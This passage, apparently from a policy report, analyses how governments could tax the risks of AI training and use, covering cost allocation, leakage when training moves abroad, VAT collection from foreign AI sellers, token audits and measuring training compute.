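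If governments recover the $900m through a charge on the hypothetical developer's $1,800m of sales, the rate is 50 cents on the dollar. A's customers, who account for 30% of sales, bear $270m. Governments could instead charge per prompt. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, the charge is about a tenth of a cent each if the model stays in service for a year, or half that if it lasts two. If A's customers pay high prices and send only 20% of the prompts, their share falls to $180m. Nobody knows at launch how long the model will last or how well it will sell. If it sold twice as well as forecast, a charge of 50 cents on the dollar would raise $1,800m for a $900m risk.

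There is no correct rule to find here, because no particular customer caused the run. Someone who cancels an order for a ton of steel prevents that ton's emissions. Someone who cancels a subscription to an existing model does nothing about the risk that its training created. The charge can even do some damage of its own. A customer who values an answer at $1.20 will buy it for $1 but not for $1.50, so the customer and the developer both lose and the run is no safer for it. (Misuse is different, since each new customer may add some risk.)

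The charge could still prevent the training run if the developer expected it. With the 50% charge on all its sales, the developer would keep $900m, less than the run's $1,000m cost, so it would cancel. In that case, the rule for sharing out the risk would affect only who would have paid, and a legislature could pick the simplest rule.

Countries could easily pick different measures, though. If A divides by revenue, it claims $270m. If everyone else divides by prompts, they claim 80% of the $900m, or $720m, and the developer owes $990m for a $900m risk. If A divides by prompts and everyone else by revenue, the total is $810m.

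## How easily can each tax be escaped by moving?

Trade economists have known for decades that if a tax covers everything a country produces, it makes little difference in the long run whether the government collects it where products are made or where they are used. But an AI tax covers only one industry, and a training run can move abroad much more easily than the people who use the finished model.

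### When origin and destination come to the same thing

Suppose country A exports chairs and imports coffee. A chair sells for $100 worldwide, the worker who makes it earns the whole $100, and a bag of coffee costs $10, so the wage for making one chair buys ten bags. Now A taxes everything it produces at 20% of its value. The world price of chairs doesn't change, so the employer pays $20 in tax and can afford a wage of only $80, which buys eight bags. If A instead puts a 25% tax on everything its residents buy and exempts exports, the worker still earns $100 but coffee costs $12.50, so the wage again buys eight bags. The worker also has to do the same amount of work to buy a chair under either tax.

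If wages are slow to fall, a cheaper currency has the same effect by making imports more expensive. The argument goes back to the economist Abba Lerner, who showed in 1936 that a tax on imports and a tax on exports are equivalent. Devereux and colleagues admit in *Destination-Based Cash Flow Taxation* that there is very little evidence on how exchange rates respond to border adjustments. The closest they find is a 2013 study by de Mooij and Keen of 30 developed countries between 1965 and 2009. Some of these countries raised VAT and cut employers' social contributions, which has much the same effect as raising a destination-based tax on profit. In the euro area, where a member's currency can't adjust on its own, the change tended to raise net exports for a while, but elsewhere it had no effect.

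The equivalence holds only if the tax rate is uniform across all sectors, prices or currencies adjust, and markets are competitive. Devereux and colleagues call such conditions demanding. Bond and Gresik (2021), in *On the Incentive Compatibility of Universal Adoption of Destination-Based Cash Flow Taxation*, find another way it can fail. In their two-country model, a multinational has a fixed stock of managerial skill that it can use in either country, and border adjustments affect what it produces and where. The same may apply to AI developers, whose researchers seem much like that stock of skill.

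A tax on AI alone fails the first condition. If A taxes only chairs made there, at a fifth of their value, wages in A still depend on all the other employers, who still pay $100. The chair maker has $80 left after tax and can't hire anyone, so it closes or leaves. If A instead taxes only the chairs its residents buy, foreign and domestic makers bear the same tax, exports bear none, and making chairs in A is as worthwhile as before. AI developers are in the chair maker's position, because a tax that only they pay won't move A's wages or currency enough to compensate them.

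Unlike the chair maker, AI developers may earn large profits. The hypothetical developer expects a profit of $800m, so it can absorb a good deal of tax before it has to do anything. How much it will pay depends on what it would cost to leave.

### A $900m tax escaped for $100m

The developer pays the tax or moves, whichever costs less. It cancels the run only if both would cost more than the $800m, leaving no profit. The first two rows of the table use the example's moving cost of $100m, and the last two show what would happen if moving were harder.

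| Tax on the run ($m) | Cost of moving ($m) | Developer's choice | Profit ($m) | Revenue for A ($m) | Expected harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100 | Stays and pays | 755 | 45 | 900 |
| 900 | 100 | Trains abroad | 700 | 0 | 900 |
| 900 | 500 | Trains abroad | 300 | 0 | 900 |
| 900 | 850 | Cancels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If moving costs $100m, no tax on training in A can stop this run. A could collect at most $100m, because a higher tax would drive the run abroad, and $100m is too little to make a project with an $800m profit unattractive. A tax above that level would also increase the world's net loss from $100m to $200m on the example's figures, because the developer would spend $100m on moving and the expected harm would stay the same.

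An origin-based tax can still stop less profitable runs. Suppose ten developers in A each plan a run, with profits of $50m, $150m and so on up to $950m, and each can move for $100m. A tax of $900m stops the first run, because neither paying nor moving would leave a profit. The other nine move, so leakage is 90%. A tax of $90m also stops only the first run, but the other nine stay and pay $810m in total. The higher tax therefore prevents no more harm than the lower one and raises $810m less.

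Moving can also become cheaper over time, because a developer that has already set up abroad for one run can move the next one for less. A permanent tax is therefore easier to escape than a temporary one. Other countries may also subsidise the move. If country B offers the hypothetical developer $60m to come, moving costs it only $40m, and even a $45m tax is enough to drive the run out of A. *Basic Choices in Considering Reform* (2021), another chapter by Devereux and colleagues, argues that for this reason countries are under much more pressure to cut origin-based taxes, and under very little to match a neighbour's lower VAT.

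### What makes up the cost of moving

The $100m is an invented figure, and a real one would have several parts.

Electricity prices are probably a minor obstacle. For a run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days, paying 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour adds only $12m. Finding 100 megawatts at short notice, or a data centre with enough suitable chips, is a much bigger problem. A developer that has to wait for someone to build a data centre may lose far more than the cost of the power. If the hypothetical model would earn its $1,800m evenly over two years before a better model replaced it, each month of delay would cost $75m, so a six-week delay would cost more than the $100m assumed for the whole move.

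Local opposition can also slow building at home. American voters favoured limits on data-centre development in 53 of the 54 local measures decided by 20 November, according to Ballotpedia figures in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). A shortage of towns willing to accept data centres makes moving abroad relatively cheaper, whether or not there is a tax. But foreign towns may object too. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* describes a proposed data centre in Queensland, with Anthropic as its long-term main tenant, that drew 595 public submissions opposing it or asking for a delay.

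A company may not need to move most of its staff to escape a tax based on where computing takes place, because engineers can run a training job over a network. A researcher in A who uses rented chips in B would not trigger such a tax in A. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower marginal tax rates, but that research concerns taxes on income and profit, which a company can't escape just by renting a computer elsewhere.

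Security is a reason both for and against moving. A developer that moves has to protect its model's weights at the new site, possibly from the host country's spies or other countries' spies operating there. The head of Australia's domestic intelligence agency has called data centres "equal hype, opportunity, and threat" for this sort of reason. But Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, argues that American companies need some infrastructure outside America in case something happens to what they have at home.

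Legal restrictions can be the biggest obstacle to moving. If the taxing country also controls exports of the necessary chips, it may be able to keep them from foreign data centres, leaving companies nowhere to move. Few countries other than the United States have that power.

### How data centres have responded to taxes

The best numbers come from American states, which compete for data centres with tax breaks. Nearly three-quarters offer incentives, according to Fortune (2026), including exemptions from sales and property tax. Texas requires an investment of at least $200m to qualify.

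Georgia exempts computer servers and some construction materials from sales tax. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), which summarises a study by the University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute, attributes 30% of the state's data centres to the exemption and concludes that the other 70% would exist without it. The exemption cost the state $474.2m in forgone tax in fiscal year 2025, and the activity that the institute credits to it brought back $41.5m in state tax.

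A response of 30% is large for a sales tax, which adds a few per cent to the price of equipment. But companies can choose between Georgia and Tennessee much more easily than between Georgia and Finland, because American states share a currency, a federal legal system and most of their customers. The institute's figure also covers data centres of all kinds, many of which do no training. And a $900m charge on a $1,000m training run is far larger than a sales tax, so the 70% who would have come to Georgia anyway might well leave a country that imposed it.

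The Tax Foundation says state tax plays "a meaningful role" in the choice of location, along with factors such as electricity costs, grid reliability and climate. This seems about right for small taxes. The think tank also says the investments are certain to happen and only their location is undecided. If that is true of training runs, a tax in one place would move them rather than prevent them.

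There is much less evidence on how data centres respond to national taxes, and none of the American AI taxes now before a legislature has been in force long enough to provide any. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on data centres encourage companies to move computing to another state or country. They say this would happen less if several governments acted together, but they don't estimate how much computing would move.

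### Training away from home

Chinese developers provide the clearest evidence that a company can train far from its head office. The United States bans exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* reports that Chinese AI labs have got round the ban by sending their data to foreign data centres that have these chips. The practice is common enough that the US government has acted on it. The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies* reports that the administration issued new rules on remote access to advanced American chips on 16 November 2026.

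A Chinese lab that trains abroad gets chips it can't buy at home, which may be worth more to it than any tax saving would be to an American lab. Chinese labs' use of foreign data centers therefore shows that training abroad is feasible, but not how high a tax would make it worthwhile for an American lab.

American companies are building abroad too. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* mentions plans by Meta and Anthropic to expand into Canada, and Google has announced a €13 billion investment in Finland. Some of this infrastructure will answer requests from nearby customers. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) lists shorter delays for users, local data rules, electricity and operating costs as reasons to build overseas. But a developer with chips in several countries can probably move a training run between them for much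 less than the cost of starting afresh.

A US tax on training would be harder to escape by moving if President Trump carried out a threat he made on 20 November. He said that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres in other countries. He gave no rate or date and said he hadn't yet told his officials. Only Congress can create a tax, though it can delegate some powers by statute, and he named no law that would let him impose one. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Trump's stated reason was that China would otherwise take the data centres, so the proposal isn't an attempt to price AI risk.

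It would nevertheless let a country collect more from an origin-based tax. If A charged its own companies $300m for training abroad, the hypothetical developer's cost of moving would rise from $100m to $400m, and A could collect up to $400m on training at home. That is still less than the $800m needed to stop the run. The charge would also fall on companies that built abroad to serve foreign customers, and it would give founders a reason to start new AI companies elsewhere.

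### Customers mostly stay put

Moving training to another country doesn't change what a developer owes under a destination-based tax. If A charges 10% on the developer's $540m of sales in A, the bill is $54m whether the model was trained in A, in Finland or on a ship. Faivre and Cen recommend considering taxes on consumption for this reason, and Irwin and colleagues argue that companies could otherwise run their models in low-tax countries.

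*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates AI computing moving from entirely inside a country to mostly outside it. A levy on the AI value recognised in the country raises the same amount throughout, while revenue from a tax tied to the servers would shrink. This result follows from how the model defines the levy, so it illustrates the logic but is not independent evidence for it. A levy that nobody can escape by moving servers can still reduce output. When the simulation lets the supply of AI shrink in response to the levy, output settles at about 78% of its untaxed level, and revenue is roughly 5% to 25% lower than it would be without that response. The simulation concerns public revenue and does not estimate AI risk.

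Customers rarely move to get a cheaper chatbot, but they can avoid a tax on use by hiding where they are, which is a collection problem. A developer can stop selling in A. Businesses can lose work to competitors in other countries even if they don't move.

### Firms that use AI

Suppose a translation agency in country A sells each job for $100, of which $20 goes on AI and $5 is profit. A 3% levy on AI adds 60 cents to its costs, which it can absorb. But the 50% levy that would recover the hypothetical run's $900m of expected harm adds $10, so the agency must raise its price or lose money on every job. A rival in country B, where AI is untaxed, can still sell to the agency's customers for $100.

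A levy on AI raises a firm's costs by the levy rate multiplied by AI's share of those costs. A 50% levy would raise costs by only 0.25% for a steel mill that spends 0.5% of its budget on AI, but it would bankrupt a translation agency that spends much of its budget on AI. As firms replace more of their staff with AI, more of them will face cost increases like the agency's.

When the agency loses a job to B, the AI use moves there too. The developer sells the same number of tokens, but A collects no tax on them, and any harm that grows with use remains. If businesses like this accounted for $200m of the developer's $540m of sales in A and half of that moved abroad, A's 10% levy would raise $44m instead of $54m.

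A VAT avoids this problem because it covers the translation as well as the AI. A firm reclaims the VAT on what it buys, exports leave tax-free, and the government charges the full amount on the final sale to a resident, whoever made the product. Devereux and colleagues give a similar example of an American steelmaker that sells to a French carmaker. Under their profit tax, the United States doesn't tax the steel when it leaves but does tax the cars that come back. An AI levy has no equivalent of the tax on the cars. If A refunded the levy to business customers, it wouldn't collect a replacement at a later stage. To tax the AI used in an imported translation, A would have to find out how much the foreign agency used.

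Irwin and colleagues would exempt business customers, which removes most of this leakage. But a government that wanted to charge for the risks of AI use would have to exempt business use or accept that some of it will move. Gordon and Patel add that when AI is an input into other goods and services, the cost of a token tax can spread across the whole economy.

### Would Cuban's token tax help foreign companies?

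Mark Cuban has proposed a tax of up to 50 cents per million tokens at commercial AI providers. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, called it a tax on American companies that would make foreign models and products more attractive. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarises David Friedman's argument that a tax on providers in effect subsidises running models abroad, because American business customers would switch to foreign providers to avoid it.

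Whether Friedman and Luckey are right depends on which providers the tax covers, which reports of the proposal don't mention. If it covers only providers in the United States, they would have a good case, because an American company could buy the same service untaxed from a foreign provider, while the American provider's customers in Germany would pay the tax. If it covers every provider that sells to Americans, a foreign provider owes as much per token as a domestic one, and buying abroad saves the customer nothing unless the provider evades the tax.

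Two parts of the objection would remain. Customers could legally avoid the tax without leaving the country by using open-source models, including foreign ones, which Cuban would exempt. American firms that use AI heavily would also still compete with foreign firms that don't pay the tax. For a firm that spends a tenth of its budget on AI, Cuban's ceiling would raise costs by 0.5% if it buys tokens at $10 per million and by 5% if it buys them at $1. So the competitive harm would be modest for users of expensive models but could be serious for firms that run cheap ones in bulk.

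Faivre and Cen describe two ways an AI tax could weaken a country's position. Developers may stay and have less to invest in research, or they may move their data centres, training, patents or reported profits abroad. A tax based on where customers are mostly removes the second problem. It also reduces the first, because foreign developers pay it on the same sales and domestic developers don't pay it on exports.

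### What carbon taxes suggest

Economists have spent much longer measuring leakage from climate policy. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared the results of 12 economic models that ran the same scenarios for the Energy Modeling Forum, a group based at Stanford. In these scenarios, a coalition of industrialised countries cuts its emissions and the rest of the world does not. Leakage ranged from 5% to 19% across the models, with a mean of 12%. Border adjustment reduced the mean to 8%.

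These are simulations, and studies of real policies have found mixed results. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, used trade data to compare countries that took on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol with countries that didn't. The emissions from making the goods that committed countries imported from uncommitted ones rose by about 8%. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, tracked the regional emissions of 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, 261 of them covered by the European Union's carbon market. They found no sign that these companies had shifted emissions out of Europe, and concluded that modest differences in carbon prices don't cause leakage. The carbon price was low for much of that period, and many factories received their permits free.

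The European Union's border charge is too new to provide much evidence. Importers only had to report emissions until January 2026, when they became liable for the charge. They can't buy the certificates for 2026 imports until February 2027.

An AI training tax could leak much more than a carbon tax. A cement works can't move without abandoning its kiln, and cement is heavy and expensive to ship, whereas a developer can rent chips elsewhere and sell the finished model worldwide over the internet. A tax near $900m on a single run would also be far larger than the modest price differences in the European study. Leakage in the ten-developer example was 90%, more than four times the highest figure in the Energy Modeling Forum's comparison. Some developers might still stay and pay the tax, because only a few places have enough chips and power for the largest runs, governments restrict who can buy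 the chips, and developers who are racing each other will pay a lot to avoid delay.

Leakage can also happen without anyone moving. When a group of countries burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more, which accounts for much of the leakage in the climate models. Chips could work the same way. If a tax in country A led to fewer training runs there and chipmakers still sold everything they could make, the spare chips would go to buyers elsewhere, perhaps at a lower price, and some of those buyers would use them to train models. A border charge on country A's imports of AI would not prevent that.

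There appears to be no measured or modelled estimate of how much AI training or use would shift abroad if a country taxed it. The closest simulation tests different assumed server locations but doesn't predict how many servers would move. An estimate would require knowing what moving would cost developers, who have good reason to understate that cost while lobbying against a tax. Rents and waiting times for the same chips in different countries would be harder to misrepresent.

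## Can tax authorities collect it?

Sellers can't easily escape a tax on sales by moving, but a government still has to collect it from companies that may have no office, staff or bank account in the country. Tax offices have for years collected VAT from foreign sellers of films, games and software, and OpenAI and Anthropic already pay it. With a tax on training, the taxpayer is easy to find because it owns or rents an enormous building, but what happens inside is difficult to measure.

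### How VAT reaches a foreign seller

Many older VAT laws treated a service as supplied wherever the seller performed it. If an American company streamed a film to a viewer in another country, the sale counted as American and the viewer's country collected no VAT. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) explain that a country has to replace this rule before it can tax imported services. They recommend following the 2017 guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For most services, those guidelines use the customer's location as a proxy for the place of consumption.

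The law also has to make someone pay the tax. For sales to consumers, the usual method is vendor registration, in which the foreign seller signs up with the customer's tax office and pays it directly. Hebous and colleagues cite a 2021 count of more than 60 countries that use this method for online services and cheap imported goods. In Ukraine, a foreign company has to register once its yearly sales of digital services there pass 1 million hryvnia, a little over $20,000. According to UA.News' *The Google tax brought Ukraine 17.5 billion hryvnia in 2026* (2026), the company then works out which customers are in Ukraine, calculates VAT at 20%, files a short electronic return and sends the money in dollars or euros.

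A company that sells throughout the European Union can file a single VAT return through the EU's One Stop Shop instead of registering in each of the 27 countries. Stripe's *Introduction to EU VAT and European VAT OSS* explains that a company from outside the EU can register in any member state, which then passes the other countries their share. OpenAI seems to use the scheme, since a user posted a One Stop Shop number from OpenAI's billing details in *Country of invoice origin*, a thread on the company's forum.

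Most of the proposed AI taxes are American, but the United States has no VAT. Its states charge sales tax, and since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling they can require sellers with no premises in the state to collect it. Hebous and colleagues report that this raised little extra money at first, which is consistent with many large online sellers having already collected the tax. A federal levy on AI sales could copy the states' methods, but there is no national sales tax return that Congress could add it to.

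### Finding the customer

A developer doesn't see its customers, so it has to infer where they are. Mondaq's *Specifics Of Taxation Of Electronic Services In The Philippines* lists the evidence that Philippine law accepts, including the billing address, IP address, SIM card country and payment details. According to Anthropic's *Understanding your billing address and tax calculation*, the company charges tax based on the customer's billing address, which it takes from the payment card for most plans bought online. A business outside the United States that wants a different, fixed address must submit a VAT certificate.

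A foreign bank card is harder to get than a false IP address, which a cheap virtual private network (VPN) subscription provides. But a card only shows where its holder banks. If a student from country A studies in country B and pays with a card from home, A will receive the tax even though the student uses the service in B. Such errors matter little to VAT collectors as long as they are small and go both ways.

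Business customers usually account for the tax themselves (a "reverse charge"). In Japan, OpenAI has added 10% consumption tax to direct purchases since January 2025, but it charges none to businesses with negotiated contracts, which report the tax to the Japanese authorities. Sellers often identify a business by its tax number. In *GST no longer being charged after adding GST number in India*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer in India wrote that the 18% tax on his purchases disappeared once he entered a tax number. Consumers therefore have a reason to enter somebody else's number. OpenAI warns in *Updating billing information, Tax ID, and VAT ID* that it may remove invalid numbers and charge the tax.

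The law can make an app store responsible for the tax on purchases made through it. Google, for example, calculates and pays Ukrainian VAT on Play store purchases, so the tax office deals with one company instead of thousands of app makers. This would be harder with a levy that depended on a model's risk, because the store would have to know which model each app runs on and when the app maker switches to another.

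### Collecting through banks

In Costa Rica, when a cardholder pays a foreign service on the government's list, the card issuer adds 13% VAT and sends it to the tax office. The Tico Times reports that the list grew from 161 providers to 181 in September 2026, with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok among the additions. The developer doesn't have to cooperate or know about the tax, so this is the best option against a seller that ignores tax offices.

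But a card issuer knows very little about what it is taxing. A Costa Rican who books a hotel abroad may pay the 13% and then have to apply for a refund. A finance ministry official told The Tico Times that the ministry would rather have platforms register. In 2023, EY noted that for some services on the list, issuers withhold the tax only if the service's exact name appears in the transaction. Some customers don't use cards. OpenAI also accepts Pix bank transfers in Brazil and the GoPay wallet in Indonesia, so countries like these would need other payment firms to withhold the tax too.

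Banks can also help by reporting payments. Since 2024, payment firms in the EU have had to report anyone who receives more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter. Tax officials can search a central database of these reports for sellers that haven't registered.

Kazakhstan has used bank data to check an AI company. Its tax office compares residents' payments to foreign platforms with the VAT those platforms pay. Tengrinews' *ChatGPT underpaid taxes to Kazakhstan* reports that OpenAI, which registered there in May 2025, paid 1.8 billion tenge (under $4m) in back taxes for 2025 after receiving a notice. That is the VAT on about $30m of sales at the 12% rate given in the Government of Kazakhstan's *Foreign Online Platforms Have Paid 118.4 Billion Tenge to Kazakhstan's Budget*.

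The tax office found problems at 77 foreign companies for that year, and only about eight had settled after a notice. Officials haven't published how much the others owe, so it is hard to estimate from these counts what share of the money is missing. Foreign platforms paid a total of 57.6 billion tenge for 2025. Since the start of 2026, Kazakhstan has been able to block the sites of companies that don't register or that ignore notices, and a large developer has much more to lose from that than a small one.

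Revenue is growing in other countries too. Ukraine collected 17.5 billion hryvnia from foreign digital sellers in the first ten months of 2026, a third more than a year earlier. It had 166 registered sellers by November and named Anthropic among the largest payers. UA.News attributes part of the growth to exchange rates and new registrations. OpenAI and Anthropic both registered in Azerbaijan on 1 September 2026, according to Day.Az's *OpenAI, Apple и Netflix теперь платят НДС в Азербайджане*. Azerbaijan lists only 24 foreign sellers, and the seven that registered in 2025 declared 15.5 million manats (about $9m) of VAT for that year.

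So a country of modest size can tax the big AI developers' paying customers with the machinery it already has, at VAT rates.

### Why a corrective levy can't copy VAT

Businesses reclaim the VAT they pay, so a law firm that pays $200 of VAT on $1,000 of AI services deducts the $200 from its own VAT bill. Some countries don't collect VAT on services that fully taxable businesses import, because the businesses would reclaim all of it.

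A corrective levy shouldn't refund businesses, since their use carries risk too. Suppose businesses account for $400m of the hypothetical developer's $540m of sales in A. A 10% levy with refunds for businesses would raise $14m instead of $54m, and businesses would have no reason to use less AI or pick a safer model.

A levy that businesses can't deduct is harder to collect than VAT. Under a reverse charge, the buyer reports the VAT instead of the seller. A law firm that buys $1,000 of AI services gains nothing by leaving the purchase off its VAT return, because it would have deducted the $200 of VAT anyway. With a 10% levy that it can't deduct, it would save $100 by not reporting the purchase. The tax office would do better to make developers charge the levy to every customer, whether or not the customer has a tax number.

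The levy could also tax the same use of a model twice. If an app maker buys $100 of tokens and uses them in a tax-advice service it sells for $300, a 10% levy on both sales comes to $40. Charging only the developer's sale avoids this, much as governments tax spirits when they leave the distillery.

Sellers also have a reason to call their product something other than AI. Vedomosti's *Вычислительный компонент* (2026) describes two Russian services, Chad and GPTunneL, that give customers access to foreign AI models. Russia exempts software on a national register from VAT, so the two companies charge a licence fee for their registered program and add no VAT. Cloud companies that offer the same models have to add 22%. Customers of the two services still pick a foreign model and pay according to use. The digital ministry says the exemption covers only the Russian program, and the companies reply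 that the Russian program is what they sell. The companies still owe VAT on what they buy from abroad. If a levy applied only to AI, any seller whose product combines AI with ordinary software could try something similar.

### Lessons from digital services taxes

Digital services taxes are closer to an AI levy than VAT is. They take a small percentage of large companies' revenue from a few online activities, mainly advertising and marketplaces. The tax is charged in the country where the users are, and business customers get no refund. Governments introduced these taxes to raise revenue from companies whose profits they struggled to tax, not to reduce harm. Cole's *Tariffs by Another Name*, a Tax Foundation paper hostile to these taxes, puts most rates at 2–3%, with extremes of 1.5% in Poland and 7.5% in Hungary and Turkey.

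Thresholds keep the number of taxpayers small. The United Kingdom's digital services tax applies only to groups with at least £500m of worldwide revenue from the covered services and more than £25m from British users. For 2020–21, 18 groups paid it, and five of them paid about 90% of the total. An AI levy would probably be just as concentrated. But a revenue threshold is a poor fit for risk, since a new developer with a very capable model and few customers would owe nothing. Cole objects to revenue thresholds even for ordinary taxes, because a company with €800m of global revenue pays the French tax while a competitor with €700m sells the same advertising untaxed. A threshold based on training compute or test results would suit an AI levy better.

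Companies have passed much of the cost to customers. Google lists surcharges of 5% in Austria and 2% in the United Kingdom, the same as the tax rates there. Before France introduced its tax, an impact assessment predicted that consumers would bear 55% of it, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the targeted internet companies 5%. Customers have sometimes paid the VAT on AI too. BusinessDay's *Nigerians to pay more for ChatGPT on OpenAI's 7.5% VAT* reports that a ChatGPT Plus subscription in Nigeria rose from 31,500 naira to 33,862.50, an increase of exactly 7.5%.

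A higher price shifts some of the tax onto customers, which is a problem if the government wants rich AI companies to pay for retraining workers. If the harm comes from use, though, the government wants a higher price because customers will use less. Hebous and colleagues find that imports of digital services fell relative to other services in countries that adopted these taxes. This is consistent with higher prices, but they warn that their method doesn't show clearly who bore the cost.

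The taxes have also angered the United States, where most of the companies that pay them are based. The Trump administration has opened reviews that could lead to tariffs, and several recent American trade agreements commit the other country not to adopt digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Congress considered a retaliatory tax, Section 899, but dropped it after a G7 deal. The taxes at issue raise modest sums. Britain's raised £0.8bn in the 2024–25 fiscal year, compared with £171bn from VAT.

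A levy on AI sales would invite the same reaction, because a country with no large developers would collect nearly all of it from foreign ones, even if the law were worded neutrally. Irwin and colleagues expect the United States and China to use their power to oppose token taxes, and suggest that groups of countries adopt them together. They point out that the EU enforced its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

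### Counting tokens

Tax inspectors have long experience checking bills, which is what they need to do to collect a percentage of sales. A fixed charge per token requires a token count, but only the developer can see the whole process that produces the tokens. The number of tokens in a sentence varies with the model and the language, and many models also write out long reasoning that the customer never sees. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the think tank American Action Forum, told Bloomberg Government that it is hard to pin down what one token is.

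Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage charge, but they still want token counts checked, because a company could report fewer tokens to the government than it bills to customers. They give the job to the cloud company whose computers run the model and set out a sequence of checks.

The cloud company first does a black-box audit, checking the reported count against its own logs and the model's inputs and outputs without seeing how the model works inside. If it can't confirm the count, the government charges a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. Norway uses a similar method, known as a norm tax. If the standard charge doesn't work either, outside auditors get access to the model itself in a white-box audit.

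Suppose people in A send a model 10 million requests a day, the standard is 2,000 tokens per request, and the developer reports 12 billion tokens. The government would charge for 20 billion. At Mark Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents per million tokens, the difference is $4,000 a day, or about $1.5m a year, which wouldn't pay for much auditing. A standard amount also gives the developer less reason to use fewer tokens, because it may be charged for the average anyway.

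Irwin and colleagues say that black-box audits and standard rates are both unsolved problems, so for now the government would need white-box audits. The researchers would prefer to keep these as a last resort because developers guard their models as trade secrets. Nobody can yet reliably estimate hidden reasoning tokens from outside. A company might also run a cheap model while claiming to run an expensive one, which would defeat a standard rate that depends on the type of model. The researchers suggest work on watermarks in model output and on secure chips that could certify what ran on them.

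Another weakness of the plan is that the cloud company isn't impartial. The developer may be one of its biggest customers, or the two may be the same company, as with Google. Irwin and colleagues say that the same duties would apply to a combined company, but it would then be auditing itself. And if the cloud company is in Virginia, a tax office in Kazakhstan can't easily compel it to cooperate. For a levy on paid use, comparing bank payments with tax returns, as Kazakhstan already does, seems a much better check than counting tokens.

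### How buyers can avoid the levy

Free users are the largest gap in a levy on sales, because they buy nothing. A charge on tokens could include them, but without payment cards the developer would have to locate them by IP address or phone number. If the free service shows advertisements, a government could tax the advertising revenue according to where the viewers are, as digital services taxes do.

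A multinational can also buy AI in another country. Suppose a carmaker with headquarters in B signs a $5m-a-year contract there, and half the employees who use the AI work in A. Anthropic's tax calculation uses one billing address, which is supposed to be the main place of business that receives the product, so all $5m would normally count as a sale in B. A would lose little VAT, because the carmaker could have reclaimed it, but a 10% levy would bring in $250,000 a year less for A. A could require employers to declare AI that their staff in A use under foreign contracts, and check the declarations against staff accounts. That would work for large companies but hardly for freelancers.

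Consumers can disguise their location with a foreign card or a friend's account. On a $20 subscription, this would save them $2 a month under a 10% levy, and few people would bother. Under the 50% levy needed to recover the hypothetical run's $900m of expected harm, it would save them $10 a month, plus any VAT avoided. The highest single national rate in Avalara's *Global VAT and GST on digital services* is Norway's 25%, so experience with VAT doesn't show how many people would cheat at 50%. Anyone planning a cyberattack has other reasons to hide and might pay with a stolen card.

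Customers can also run a model with published weights on their own computers. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their scheme, since there is no cloud company between the user and the tax office. They suggest an international register of advanced chips and research into hardware that could report what it is used for. A tax office that took this approach would look for chips instead of sales, as it would to enforce a tax on training.

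### Measuring a training run

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes. It needs planning permission, a grid connection or its own power plant, and a very large delivery of chips. If the owner doesn't pay its taxes, officials can seize the equipment, whereas Kazakhstan can only block a website. Officials also have few companies to watch, because few can afford the largest training runs.

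Electricity is the easiest thing to measure. Faivre and Cen point out that utilities already record how much electricity and water data centres use, but that separating out the AI share is much harder. They ask, for example, whether electricity counts as AI-related if it powers a search engine whose results later help train a model. For a tax on training, the tax office would also have to separate training from other AI work.

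Training compute is harder to measure than electricity. Engineers can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they reached. Suppose a run uses 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 100 days at 40% of top speed. The estimate is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors can count the chips and see how long they ran, but the 40% comes from the developer's own records. If the developer claims 30%, the estimate drops by a quarter, which would save it $225m on a $900m tax. The electricity bill helps inspectors catch a false claim, because chips draw less power when they work less.

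The government could avoid the argument by taxing chip-days. This run uses 5 million, so a $900m tax comes to $180 per chip-day. Developers would then have a reason to get more computation out of each chip, and the tax would gradually become less closely tied to the size of the model.

Developers already estimate training compute, because the EU's AI Act uses it to decide which models face extra duties. A 20% error rarely moves a model across a threshold, but it would change a $900m tax by $180m. The rate would also need regular updates. Irwin and colleagues note that if a developer finds a way to produce the same tokens with half the FLOP, a tax on FLOP is halved too. Similarly, if better methods let developers train an equally dangerous model with half the compute, the tax would be halved even though the risk stayed the same.

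### Separating training from use

Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether the job is pre-training or inference, according to research that Irwin and colleagues cite. These records give the tax office a source other than the taxpayer when a developer rents its computers, but not when it owns its data centre.

Even honest records can be disputed, because training and use overlap. When post-training rewards a model for good answers, producing the answers is inference and adjusting the model is training. If the tax covers only the adjusting, most of the computation may go untaxed.

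A simple rule would treat all of a developer's computing as training unless the developer can match it to customer requests. The burden of proof would then fall on the developer, which has billing records to use as evidence. The rule would also tax safety testing unless the law exempted it. With an exemption, developers would describe as much of their work as possible as testing.

Training runs split between countries are even harder to tax. The National Law Review notes that chipmakers, data centres, cloud networks and developers are spread around the world, so it is unclear where a FLOP tax should apply. If country A taxes only the computing done on its territory, a developer can do 95% of a run in country B and the last 5% in A, and owe A $45m instead of $900m.

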